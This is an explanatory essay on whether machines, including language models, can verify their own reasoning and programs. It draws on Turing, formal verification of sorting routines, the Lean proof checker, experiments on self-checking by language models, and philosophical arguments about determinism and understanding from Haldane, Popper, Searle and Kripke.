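# Can a machine verify its own reasoning and programs?

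## What it means for a machine to check its own work

A machine verifies its own work if it itself carries out a procedure establishing that its answer, the reasoning behind that answer or a program it runs is correct. Philosophers, mathematical logicians and software engineers have disagreed for decades about whether any machine can do this. More recently, the dispute has extended to experiments on language models, the programs that chatbots and coding assistants run on. These models are trained on a great deal of text to continue a text piece by piece.

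The need for checking is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing gave a talk on it, *Checking a large routine* (1949), at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge. Wiedijk (2016), in *A large routine*, credits Turing with already having the main concepts behind the best approach to program verification known today. The talk describes a programmer, who writes down claims about the state of the machine at various points in the program, and a checker, who confirms the claims one by one. The dispute is about what happens when a machine takes over the checker's job, and especially when one machine does both jobs.

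"Checking" can mean four different tasks. The first is to check a single answer, and the second is to check the steps that led to it. The third, a much larger task, is to prove that a program gives the right answer on every possible input. The fourth is to certify the checker, which means showing that its approval is reliable. A machine may succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, and a proof that one is impossible does not necessarily apply to the others.

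### A sorting routine, tested and proved

Each task needs a specification, which states what a program or an argument should achieve. Verification means establishing that a piece of work meets its specification, by proof, by testing or by checking a single answer. The specification for a program that sorts numbers requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input, including repeats. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, and without the first, a program could pass by returning its input unchanged.

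*Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*, works through a sorting program of about ten lines. The program sets the first item aside, sorts the rest the same way, and then inserts that item just before the first number that is at least as large. It turns 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5 into 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 9.

Checking this one answer does not require knowing how the program works. Comparing the ten pairs of neighboring numbers shows that the output is in order, and counting shows that both lists contain two 1s, one 2, two 3s, one 4, three 5s, one 6 and one 9. Another short program could do this, as could the sorting program itself before returning its result. But the check covers only this run and does not show what the program would do with another list.

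Even this check takes more work as lists grow longer. As Kedar Namjoshi and Lenore Zuck explain in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, the order is quick to confirm, but confirming that two lists hold the same items is essentially as hard as sorting them. They avoid this difficulty with a certificate, which is extra output that makes an answer easy to check. Here the certificate gives each output item's position in the input. The checker confirms that the number at that position matches and marks the position as used, so that a program cannot pass by using one item twice. The work then grows only in proportion to the length of the list. Because the certificate depends only on the specification, one checker works for every sorting program that supplies it, however the program sorts.

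Proving the program correct is a different kind of undertaking. The claim is now that for *every* list *a*, sort(*a*) is in order and is a rearrangement of *a*. There are infinitely many lists, so no amount of testing gets there. The proof instead follows the structure of the program:

- Insertion preserves order. Suppose the program inserts *x* into an ordered list that begins with *h*. If *x* ≤ *h*, then *x* goes in front and the result is in order. If *x* is larger, *h* stays in front, *x* goes somewhere among the later items, and the same argument applies to that shorter list.
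- Insertion adds *x* and loses nothing.
- The empty list is already in order. If the program correctly sorts every list of *n* items, it also sorts every list of *n* + 1 items, because it sorts the last *n* and then inserts the first. So it sorts lists of every length.

The program must also stop, and it does, because each call works on a shorter list than the one before. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces a 1949 talk in which Turing asked for the same kind of argument about a program that computes factorials by addition alone. He said the programmer should name a quantity that keeps decreasing and reaches zero when the machine stops.

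The difference between testing and proof matters in practice. Tim Peters developed the sorting program TimSort for Python in 2002. Java and Android later adopted it, and it now runs on billions of devices. TimSort finds stretches of the input that are already in order and merges them. It sets aside only a little memory for the lengths of those stretches, on the assumption that each is longer than the next two combined. De Gouw and de Boer describe how their group tried to prove TimSort correct and failed because it contained a bug. The code enforced the assumption only on the three most recent stretches, which does not guarantee that it holds for earlier ones. The group used this finding to build an input that crashed the program. They then changed the code to examine four stretches and proved the new version correct, which took more than two million inference steps.

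Such attempts do not usually fail. The KeY Project's *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct* verified Java's other library sort, although one of the claims its programmers had written into the source code was false. *VeGo* (2026), a teaching tool, automatically proves both clauses of the specification for six sorting routines. No program can settle such questions for all programs, as Turing showed in the 1930s.

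### Checking the steps, and checking the checker

Checking the reasoning that produced an answer falls between checking one answer and checking all answers. Turing illustrated this in his talk with the sum of 1374, 5906, 6719, 4337 and 7768. Someone given only the total, 26104, has to redo the whole sum at one sitting because of the carries. If the total of each column is also written down, they can check the columns separately, in any order, and see which one contains an error.

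Checking each step of a solution can reveal errors that checking only the final answer misses. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 146 competition problems with definite answers to two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models got 80.1% of the final answers right, but graduate students with competition experience read the solutions and found the reasoning sound in only 39.7%. On 31 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models got 13 answers right, none of them with a valid argument. Far stronger models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated, but a checker that looks only at final answers would still miss every failure of this kind. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) sets a fuller standard, requiring a model to explain why each step holds if it judges a proof correct,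 or to identify the first step that fails if it judges the proof incorrect.

In ordinary prose, whether a step follows from earlier ones is partly a matter of judgment. A formal system removes that judgment by using axioms and rules of inference so exact that a program, called a proof checker, can check each step. Lean is currently the best known proof checker. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that a system like Lean contains a great deal of software that helps people build proofs, and that none of it needs to be trustworthy because a carefully written core, called the kernel, checks every finished proof against the rules. If the other software produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it. The kernel is part of the trusted base, which is the code, hardware and assumptions that must be right for a checker's approval to mean anything.

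In November 2026, a critic of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, objected that Lean's kernel had checked only how the proof was assembled, not whether the argument held. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) argues that these are the same thing for a formal proof. That seems right, as long as we separate three questions, as the paper does: whether the statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking software works, and whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The kernel cannot check the last, which is a question about the specification.

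A *sound* checker never approves wrong work, though it may fail to approve some right work. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. Approval of wrong work is called a false acceptance, and most of the trouble with language models as checkers comes from false acceptances. When a language model reads a solution and calls it correct, it is generating more text, and no rule guarantees that the verdict is true, but one can measure how often such verdicts are wrong.

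*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a checker helps by taking the share of accepted answers that are right and subtracting the share of all answers that were right before checking. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 74 accepted answers are right, or 73%, a gain of 13 percentage points. A checker that accepts every answer has a gain of zero, even though it never rejects a right one.

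Certifying the checker means showing that false acceptances cannot happen, or at least that they are rare. Namjoshi and Zuck's sorting checker is short enough that they could prove it correct with a proof assistant. Lean's kernel is harder to certify. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) defines a soundness bug as one that lets the kernel certify a false statement, and a single such statement is enough to derive any other. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that nobody had found a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel, but that a few entered Lean 4 with features added for speed. It presents a second checker for Lean, written in Lean so that people can prove things about the checker in the same language. Those proofs were only partly done in 2024.

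### What "itself" refers to

A Lean proof about a checker for Lean comes close to a machine checking itself, but "itself" is ambiguous. It may mean the same run of a program reviewing what it has just produced, or the same program run again from the start. It may also mean a separate part of the same system, as when Lean's kernel checks a proof that Lean's other software built.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) distinguishes errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. In an error of functioning, a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine's output has a meaning and is false. Running a sorting program with a bug twice on the same list can expose an error of functioning but not an error of conclusion, because without a hardware fault the program will make the same mistake both times. A separate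 routine that compares neighbors in the output will catch numbers out of order, whatever the cause.

Self-checking is less clear-cut for language models, because the text already in front of a model affects what it writes next. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then let the model continue. Across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, models reached the right answer 64.5% less often on average when the error was in their own answer. When Tsui instead took errors that models had made unprompted and presented them as a user's, the models caught only about 4% to 11% of them, so whose error it appears to be explains a limited part of what models miss.

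Reviewing work in a new session helps in some comparisons. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, put 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script and had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, review them under different conditions. On a score that combines how many errors a review finds with how many of its complaints are justified, a review in a new session reached 28.6%, while a second review in the same session as the first reached 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, too close to the new session's score to distinguish the two. How well a model checks its own work can therefore depend on whether "itself" means the model in the same session or in a new one, though a new session doesn't make the review reliable.

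### Turing's reply and the main answers

Turing's 1950 paper lists things that people say no machine will ever do, including being the subject of its own thought. That objection, if correct, would end the discussion before any of these measurements. Turing grants that answering it requires first showing that a machine has thoughts with some subject matter. Still, he says, the phrase "the subject matter of a machine's operations" seems to mean something. If a machine is solving *x*² − 40*x* − 11 = 0, that equation is part of its subject matter at the time.

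Turing argued that a machine can certainly be its own subject matter, in the sense that it can help to make up its own programs or predict the effect of changes to its own structure. It can also observe the results of its own behavior and modify its programs to achieve some purpose better. Turing called these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams", and they are now routine. His argument establishes that a machine can operate on itself, but not whether it can tell that the modified program is correct. Turing expected critics who were shown the method to think it "really rather base" because it was mechanical.

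Answers since then have differed on what checking requires. Some philosophers hold that only a free agent can check anything, because earlier causes determine a machine's verdicts, whether or not the verdicts are true. Others hold that checking requires understanding, and that a program that manipulates symbols by rule has none. A mathematical answer, based on Turing's theorem, is that no program can judge every program correctly. Logicians who build on Gödel and Löb add that a consistent and sufficiently strong reasoning system cannot prove its own reliability in general. Computer scientists who follow Manuel Blum, who began publishing on program checkers in 1988, answer that programs already test other programs, and sometimes themselves, one result at a time. Many researchers who experiment on language models treat self-checking as a matter of degree, which depends on the task and on how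 far the checker makes the same mistakes as the system it checks.

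## The view that checking requires a free agent

The claim that only a free agent can check anything began as an argument about people. Determinism is the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including every belief. Critics have long replied that anyone who believes it can no longer claim to believe it for good reasons. Knaster (1986), in *How the Self-Defeating Argument Against Determinism Defeats Itself*, summarizes the charge that if determinism is true, nobody can claim to know any proposition, including that determinism is true.

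Whether or not earlier causes determine what people do, they clearly determine what a proof checker does. Its code, its hardware and the proof it receives settle whether it accepts. If being determined in this way would prevent a person from establishing that anything is correct, it seems to prevent the checker too, even though the checker could still print the word "correct".

### From Epicurus to Haldane

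The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that someone who says everything happens by necessity cannot criticize someone who denies it, because on the first speaker's view the denial also happens by necessity. Elzein and Pernu (2019), in *To Be Able To, or To Be Able Not To?*, point out that Epicurus does not explain why an argument voiced by necessity could not be valid. Later proponents of the argument try to explain this.

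The British biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote in 1927 that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his mental processes, he had no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true (quoted in Reppert, 2023, *Haldane vs. Haldane*). They might be "sound chemically", but that would not make them sound logically. He would then have no reason to think that his brain consisted of atoms, either. In *The Inequality of Man* (1932), he wrote that if his opinions result from chemical processes in his brain, "they are determined by the laws of chemistry, not of logic". In the same book, he suspected that the human will is "to some small extent free".

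Haldane gave up the conclusion well before he retracted the argument. In *Why I am a Materialist* (1940), he recalls that the worry had pushed him, "rather reluctantly", towards the view that mind came before matter. Reading Engels and Lenin and seeing fifteen years of progress in science changed his mind. But as Reppert notes, the essay does not rebut the original argument.

Calculating machines suggested a rebuttal. In "Machines that Think", an essay in *Banned Broadcast*, Haldane (1946) described machines doing work that people had thought only a mind could do. One of them factored large numbers. To factor 10,379 by hand, one divides it by each prime up to 101 and finds that it is 97 × 107. For a 21-digit number, that method could take hundreds of millions of divisions, but the machine gave the answer in a few minutes. Its parts moved as physics required, and it still found the right factors.

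The Christian writer C. S. Lewis quoted Haldane's 1927 passage prominently in *Miracles* (1947). Haldane responded in 1954 with the article "I Repent an Error". According to the summary Reppert reproduces, Haldane now said that computers obey the laws of physics and yet fully conform to the laws of logic, and that we can compare the brain to a computer.

### Popper's question about the faulty computer

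The philosopher of science Karl Popper tried to rescue the argument in *A Revised Form of J. B. S. Haldane's Refutation of Materialism* (1977). He grants that the computer is a counterexample to what Haldane wrote in 1932, then presents a dialogue between a physicalist, who holds that only physical things exist, and an interactionist, who holds that minds and abstract things also exist and affect the physical world.

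The interactionist begins by saying that computers follow logic because people designed them to, using a great deal of logical and mathematical theory. The physicalist agrees, but replies that human brains did the designing, and that natural selection and schooling shaped those brains somewhat as an engineer shapes a computer. The interactionist then asks whether computers and brains ever make mistakes. They do, so the interactionist asks, "If computers or brains may fail, what do they fall short of?"

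The physicalist suggests several standards for judging a computer faulty. One is other computers or logic textbooks, but those contain mistakes too. Another is the principles that nearly all logicians accept, but this leaves open whether logicians accept them because they are valid or they are valid because logicians accept them. The physicalist next proposes building a logical computer and defining the standard as whatever relation holds between its input and output, but that computer may also break down. Finally, the physicalist suggests calling an inference valid if it is useful. The interactionist answers that a valid inference always preserves truth but does not always preserve usefulness. For example, a highly informative theory validly implies that 1 = 1, which is uninformative.

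The interactionist also observes that two computers can follow the same logic however much they differ physically, while a tiny physical difference can separate a working computer from a faulty one. So following logic does not seem to be a purely physical property. Popper concludes that logical standards are real but abstract. He claims that materialists have no right to say that rational argument supports materialism, though he does not claim to have refuted it, and it may be true.

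Popper is asking about the specification, and he is right that a machine cannot be its own specification. If "correctly sorted" meant whatever TimSort did, TimSort could not have had a bug. But this does not show that only a free agent can *apply* a specification. A routine that compares neighboring numbers in a sorted list applies part of a specification, even though physics determines every comparison it makes. A determinist can also accept that logical standards are abstract, since determinism is a claim about what fixes events, not about which things exist. The designers' role explains how a computer came to follow logic, which is a separate question from whether it does.

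Popper's argument needs a further step to establish freedom, which he supplied in other work. O'Hear (1984), in *Reply to Glassen*, reports that Popper allowed for deterministic calculating machines that work by the laws of logic, but denied that a person could believe something rationally in the full sense if physical causes made them believe it. Such a person would not have freely judged the arguments to be sound.

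### Glassen's argument that nobody could check

Anthony O'Hear had suggested that a determinist could answer the argument by saying that physical causes might make some people accept only positions that are reasonably argued. The philosopher Peter Glassen replied with the version of the argument most relevant to checking.

Glassen (1984), in *O'Hear on an Argument of Popper's*, supposes that A, B and C are people of this kind and that everyone else, from D to N, is not. To recognise A as reliable, D would have to check whether the positions A accepts are reasonably argued, and Glassen says that by hypothesis D cannot do this. D therefore cannot use A's reliability as a guide to the truth.

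A, B and C accept only well-argued positions, but physical causes make them do so, and on Glassen's account their perception of an argument's merits plays no part. Like D, they therefore cannot check their own positions. Physical causes might also make D to N believe, without any good argument, that A, B and C reason badly. Glassen concludes that nobody could ever tell whether any position was reasonably argued, including the position that determinism is true.

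Glassen then asks who decides which positions are reasonably argued. If some further being does, and physical causes make that being accept only well-argued positions, then the same question arises about it, and so on forever. If the being instead accepts a conclusion because it grasps that the argument is good, then, Glassen says, it is not subject to determinism in the way that the determinist says everyone is. He suspects O'Hear of imagining himself outside a closed deterministic system, judging the people inside, but determinism would not be universal if anyone stood outside.

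If A, B and C are proof checkers, the regress becomes the question of who checks the checker. Engineers face this question in practice. Glassen is concerned with what is possible in principle, and he thinks only a mind outside the chain of physical causes could end the regress.

Glassen's conclusion that D *cannot* check A does not follow from the hypothesis that D to N are not people who accept *only* well-argued positions. D could still recognize a good argument some of the time, just as someone who often makes arithmetic mistakes can still confirm that 97 × 107 is 10,379. To reach his conclusion, Glassen has to assume that nobody can be responding to reasons when physical causes produce their belief.

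O'Hear identifies the same assumption in Popper, whose argument he sets out in four steps:

1. If physical determinism is true, laws of nature necessitate everything that happens.
2. So they necessitate anyone's acceptance of determinism.
3. A rational belief is one that a person accepts because it meets rational standards.
4. Nobody can accept a belief both because laws of nature necessitate it and because it meets rational standards.

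O'Hear rejects the fourth step. Even if every mental state is a brain state with physical causes, a person can still look over their beliefs and notice that one conflicts with the evidence. Noticing this is itself a brain state, and it causes the person to give the belief up. They drop the belief both because of a brain state and because they saw that it was badly supported, and on the determinist's view these are two descriptions of the same event.

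O'Hear also tells D how to check A. D can start from statements that the whole community agrees on, such as reports of observations. D can then see who correctly predicts such things and who correctly works out past events they did not witness. Over time D learns which ways of forming beliefs tend to agree with the shared observations, and can test D's own habits in the same way. O'Hear says that a belief has the right kind of causes if they are of a type more likely than others to produce true beliefs.

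Glassen could object that physical causes also fix D's choice of starting point. They do, and O'Hear concedes that a determinist may apply the test wrongly and may even be wrong to think that the belief in determinism is rational. He claims only that a determinist can *mean* something by calling a belief rational, which is nearly all that checking requires. Researchers also use D's method to evaluate checking programs. They run the programs on problems with known answers and count the false acceptances. This gives evidence of reliability but no guarantee, and the same is true of testing a free judge.

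### A verdict with both a cause and a reason

*The Strange Case of Dr. DeVille or, Determinism and Rationality*, a later defense of the argument, tries to rule out every such test. It describes a student named Sam, whose professor connects him to a machine that produces all his judgments about which arguments are valid. The machine works on principles that have nothing to do with truth. Whenever Sam tries to re-examine a judgment, the machine controls the re-examination too and steers it to a preset result. All his judgments feel right to him, and some of them are right. But once Sam knows about the machine, he has no reason to trust any of them, even if all of them happen to be true.

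The paper argues that if determinism is true, everyone is always in Sam's position. The physical process behind a belief would presumably have produced it even if the belief had been false or the argument for it bad, and checking the belief again would be another process of the same kind.

This seems right about Sam. A second look is worthless if it is controlled by the same process and that process is insensitive to the truth. But the claim that *every* deterministic process is insensitive to the truth needs an argument, and a very simple proof checker is a counterexample.

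Suppose a program checks a single rule of inference: from "if P, then Q" and "P", conclude "Q". Someone gives it these three lines:

- If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even.
- 12 is divisible by 4.
- 12 is even.

The program compares the second line with the words between "if" and "then", and the third line with the words after "then". Both match, so it accepts the proof. If we changed only the third line to "12 is prime", the second comparison would fail and the program would reject the proof. Physical causes completely determine each verdict, but those causes include the feature that makes the step valid or invalid, so the verdict changes when that feature does.

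A program that prints "accepted" for every input is defective because it would have accepted the bad proof too. Determinism cannot be the defect, since physical causes fix the first program's verdicts just as firmly. DeVille's machine is like this second program. Knowing that a program is deterministic isn't enough to show which kind it is, but we can find out by feeding it altered proofs or by proving something about its code.

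The checker responds to the proof it is given, and that proof could easily have been different. We can therefore ask what the checker would have done with a different proof, even though it makes little sense to ask what it would have done if 12 had been odd, since 12 could not have failed to be even.

So a verdict can have a physical cause and still depend on whether the reasons are good. This does not answer the separate objection that the program doesn't *grasp* those reasons. The DeVille paper also replies, in a footnote, that we would be no better off even if the causes of our beliefs were entirely rational, because a belief can be rational only if it comes from "a free, autonomous reason". This reply assumes that rational belief requires a free reason, which the argument was supposed to prove.

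### Churchland's charge and Smith's criticism of both sides

Patricia Churchland, a philosopher of neuroscience, made the same complaint in 1981 against John Eccles, the neurophysiologist who wrote the 1977 book with Popper. Eccles had argued that people who deny free will either freely chose to deny it, which is a contradiction, or deny it as an automatic response of the nervous system. *Is Determinism self-refuting?* (Pound, 2018) reproduces a passage in which Eccles added that one does not argue rationally with a being who claims that all its responses are reflexes. J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher better known for an argument from Gödel's theorem, also held that determinism would undermine rational argument.

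Churchland's reply appears in Smith's *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments*. She wrote that if determinism is true, our reasoning has causes, but it does not follow that we do not reason. Eccles had begged the question by assuming that reasoning cannot have causes. She compared him to a defender of vitalism, the old doctrine that living things contain a vital spirit, who "refutes" critics by pointing out that without a vital spirit they would be dead and unable to argue. This refutation works only for someone who already believes that life requires a vital spirit.

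Smith thinks Churchland misdescribed her opponents by taking them to hold that free actions have no causes. They need only hold that earlier conditions are never *sufficient* for a free action, and can grant that some are necessary. On this view, a judge's training and the proof being judged both contribute to the verdict without determining it.

Even so, Smith agrees with her that the argument begs the question. He considers a version by the philosopher James Jordan, who wrote in 1969 that if determinism is true, the conditions that fix our beliefs have "no assured congruence" with the merits of what we believe. Smith answers that no determinist would accept that the causes of belief are connected only by accident to coming to know something. Someone who thinks that reasoning requires freedom needs an independent argument for it.

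Some defenders of free choice agreed that the older arguments had failed. Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen, in *Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments*, acknowledged that each side can accuse the other of begging the question, and they later developed a new version of the argument in a book. They argued that affirming determinism rationally means excluding free choice, and that the norms of rationality give no grounds for excluding it. Smith replies that determinists reject belief in free choice as false or poorly supported, which is an ordinary reason to reject a belief, and do not claim that it violates a norm of rationality. He adds that none of this makes determinism true.

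### The duty to reason well

Robert Lockie tries to supply the independent argument in his book *Free Will and Epistemology* (2018). He defends a transcendental argument, meaning one meant to show that a position rules out something its defenders need in order to defend it. A 2019 special issue of the *European Journal of Analytic Philosophy*, also titled *Free Will and Epistemology*, discussed his argument.

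For Lockie, being justified means having done one's duty as a thinker. He describes a lazy detective who fails to seal a crime scene, contaminates the DNA evidence and barely reads the witness statements. The detective sincerely believes he has found the murderer, but is unjustified because he investigated badly. Lockie then argues that a duty requires the ability to fulfill it. If determinism is true, nobody could have reasoned differently than they did, so nobody can be at fault for reasoning badly. And if nobody can be unjustified, the word "justified" loses its meaning, including for people who believe in determinism.

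Elzein and Pernu grant most of this for the sake of argument but still find a gap. If "ought" implies "can" and determinism removes the ability to conclude anything else, then nobody ought to have concluded anything else. But it does not follow that nobody ought to have reached the conclusion they did reach. To show that, Lockie would need the further principle that a person ought to do something only if they are also able *not* to do it.

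They argue that this principle is implausible. Most people cannot help believing that 1 + 1 = 2, and this does not weaken their reasons for believing it. Similarly, people have an excellent reason not to hold a hand in a flame for five minutes, even if they would be unable to do it. "Ought implies can" is attractive because it seems unfair to demand something a person cannot do, but this unfairness does not arise when the person cannot help doing what is demanded. They also reject the alternative idea that a person must be responsible for a belief to have reason to hold it. A five-year-old who works out that 5 × 5 = 25 ought to believe it, whether or not we would hold a child that age responsible for getting it right.

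Lockie compared the determinist to someone who cannot use the word "red" because they can make no sense of anything being *not* red. Elzein and Pernu reply that a thinker needs to be able to tell strong evidence from weak. Someone can do this and still be unable to believe anything on weak evidence. This fits a sound proof checker well, which is useful because it cannot accept an invalid step.

In *Determinism and Judgment*, published in the same issue, Zanetti (2019) objects that Lockie's conclusion need not trouble a determinist, because a belief may still rest on good evidence or come from a reliable process even if nobody has duties as a thinker. To answer this objection, Lockie has to show that merely judging determinism to be true commits a person to the existence of such duties, and Zanetti argues that it does not.

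In his preface to the issue, Lockie answers this kind of objection in advance. He says it is easy to point to a notion of justification that does not involve "ought", but much harder to show that such notions would be enough for every purpose if we gave up "ought" entirely, including deciding which notion of justification to adopt. It is fair to ask this of a complete theory of knowledge, but it matters less for a machine that checks proofs. If Lockie is right, Lean is not a responsible inquirer, but its kernel may still reject every invalid step.

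### Whether freedom would help

Even if only free agents can really judge, a free agent is not necessarily a better checker. Glassen ended his regress with a being that grasps whether arguments are good, but he did not say how anyone could tell that it does. A free judge can approve a bad proof, and the people who wrote TimSort and Java's other sorting routine made mistakes despite whatever freedom they had. To learn whether a free judge is reliable, we would have to look at its record or examine how it works, and we can do both with a machine. So if the regress is a problem for machines, it is also a problem for free minds.

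Freedom might even make a checker worse. If the same judge, thinking the same thoughts, could look at the same proof and reach either verdict, then the verdict depends on something other than the proof. Adding genuine randomness to the small checker above would make its verdicts undetermined and some of them wrong. Defenders of free will rightly say that freedom is more than randomness. Lockie, for example, places it in how carefully a person conducts an inquiry, and accepts that we do not choose our beliefs directly. But careful inquiry helps because it makes the verdict depend more closely on the evidence. O'Hear notes that the stronger the evidence for a belief, the less choice we seem to have about it. Descartes, whom Popper had claimed as an ally, held that a fully rational belief was one that a person found impossible to doubt.

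The philosopher Anthony Kenny drew a similar conclusion about computers in a lecture, with Lucas there to dispute it. Lucas held that if physical processes beyond my control fix my movements, my freedom is an illusion. Kenny, in *Determinism and Mind*, argues that this does not follow, and that running on deterministic principles is no reason to deny that a computer uses language. His reason for denying that the computers of his day used language was that they could not choose long-term goals of their own and so could not give their symbols any meaning, which came instead from the people who read the output.

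## The view that checking requires understanding

Kenny's doubt about computers did not depend on determinism. A machine may not understand what its verdict is about, even if the verdict depends on whether the reasons are good. The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that running a program is never enough for understanding. Saul Kripke, Brian Cantwell Smith, James Fetzer and Catherine Reason raised other doubts that bear on machine checking. These concern what a machine could check its work against, and they would remain even if the machine understood everything it read.

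### Searle's room as a proof checker

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not say so. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that the program literally understood the story.

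Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others. He recognizes the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, people outside are passing in stories and questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. In his terms, the computer has syntax but no semantics. It can type "4" when asked for 2 plus 2 without the "4" meaning anything to it.

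Searle does not discuss proof checkers, but the man in his Chinese room could act as one. He would need three lines of Chinese and a rule to accept them if the second line matches one part of the first and the third line matches the rest. He would then be doing the same job as the small checker that tested "if P, then Q" arguments, accepting the valid steps and rejecting the others without learning what they are about.

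His verdicts will also be right, because the validity of such a step doesn't depend on what P and Q mean. A person who checks a formal proof by hand does the same thing. They may know what the theorem is about, but they don't need this knowledge for the check, and it can do harm if they skip a step because they already believe the conclusion. Searle grants that "my desk adding machine has calculating capacities, but no intentionality", where intentionality means being about something. If a machine can add without intentionality, it can also check a formal proof without it.

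Searle's thought experiment cannot show that a machine without understanding would check proofs badly, because he stipulated that nobody could tell the room's answers from those of native speakers. If someone passes in a proof and asks whether it is right, the room must do as well as a competent Chinese reader. This includes proofs in ordinary prose, which look harder to check because whether "the other case is similar" is true depends on what the two cases are. We would need experiments to find out whether any real program performs this well.

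One reply to Searle is that the man is only part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. The dispute matters a great deal to the philosophy of mind but much less to checking. If Searle is right, one might reasonably prefer to say that mathematicians verify proofs *with* Lean, not that Lean verifies them, but this would not change how often Lean accepts a bad proof.

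Searle denies that a program could produce understanding merely by running, but he doesn't deny that machines can understand. He says that brains are machines, and that an artifact with the same causal powers as a brain could think. The physicist Roger Penrose gives understanding a larger role in mathematics, but his argument relies on Gödel's theorem.

### Kripke and the machine that fell from the sky

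Kripke argued against functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a program, which can run on many kinds of hardware. In *Kripke on Functionalism*, Burgess (2016) reconstructs the argument from a long footnote in a 1982 book and the transcript of a 1984 lecture.

No physical machine gives the right product for every pair of numbers, because its memory is limited and it eventually breaks down. Doing so therefore can't be what makes it true that a machine multiplies. We can define "nultiplication" as an operation that gives the ordinary product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero otherwise. If the limit is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe, every answer the machine ever gives will fit nultiplication as well as it fits multiplication.

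We can say that the machine *would* give the right product for larger numbers if it did not malfunction or run out of memory, but only if we consider it as running a particular program. To malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics does not determine what an object is supposed to do.

The same problem arises with small numbers. Suppose that a machine "fell from the sky", in Kripke's phrase, and that it prints 1, 3, 4 when we enter 3, 1, 4, 1. If it is meant to sort, it has lost an item, but if it is meant to list which numbers occur, it is working perfectly. We could not tell which it is meant to do even from a complete description of its atoms. Popper's question about what a faulty computer falls short of therefore cannot be answered by examining the computer alone. We rarely notice this because ordinary computers have designers who intended them to do something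 in particular.

So the specification has to come from outside the machine's behavior, as it already does in engineering. Burgess notes that once we name a program, "malfunctioning as an implementation of *this* program" arguably describes a physical property. Likewise, once someone specifies that the output must keep repeated items, the machine can store that specification and detect that 1, 3, 4 is wrong. Kripke could ask what makes the stored symbols a specification of sorting rather than of something else, and the answer would again involve the people who wrote them.

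Kripke's book raises the same problem about what a person means by "+". PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* explains that everything someone has done with the symbol so far may also fit "quaddition", which agrees with addition only for numbers below some limit. Asking the person doesn't help, because they will say that they are adding, and we can then ask what makes their word "adding" mean addition. If the argument ruled out checking by machines, it would also rule out checking by people.

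Some philosophers think the original argument fails. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that the usual account of how physical systems compute functions needs only a small addition to answer Kripke without circular reasoning. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis suggest that some distinctions are built into nature, like the planes along which a crystal splits. On this view, a machine that behaves roughly like a multiplier counts as multiplying because multiplication is the more natural operation. Burgess finds this hard to believe. But even if both replies fail, a checker can still work if someone has specified what it should check for.

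### What a proof about a program leaves out

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. The people assessing the threat did not believe the report because the system was new, international tensions were not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was in New York.

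Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the warning system correct would not have prevented the false alarm. Designers begin with a model that includes only some features of the world, and they write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. If the model leaves out the moon, a proof that the program meets the specification will not take the moon into account.

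Smith therefore wants to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", since the proof compares two formal descriptions and either may be wrong. He imagines a specification that requires two numbers whose product is *C*. A program could provably satisfy it and still return 1 and 14 when given 14, though its author wanted 2 and 7. If the author then rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14.

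A better specification fixes that example, but Smith's deeper worry is about the relation between the model and the world. Model theory, a precise branch of logic, studies how descriptions relate to models, but Smith says nobody has a theory of how models relate to the things they represent. Simulations do not provide one, because they are also built from models. One of his everyday examples is traffic lights that fail to detect bicycles because their designers modeled traffic as objects containing a lot of metal.

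Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, identifies a different gap, between an algorithm and a program running on a computer. An algorithm is a logical structure, so we can prove things about it by deduction. A running program is a physical cause of events, and Fetzer argues that no deduction can guarantee what a physical thing will do. This problem would remain even if every model were perfect, whereas Smith's does not depend on computers failing. Smith also mentions a physical failure at Thule, where an attempt to override the false alarm failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable.

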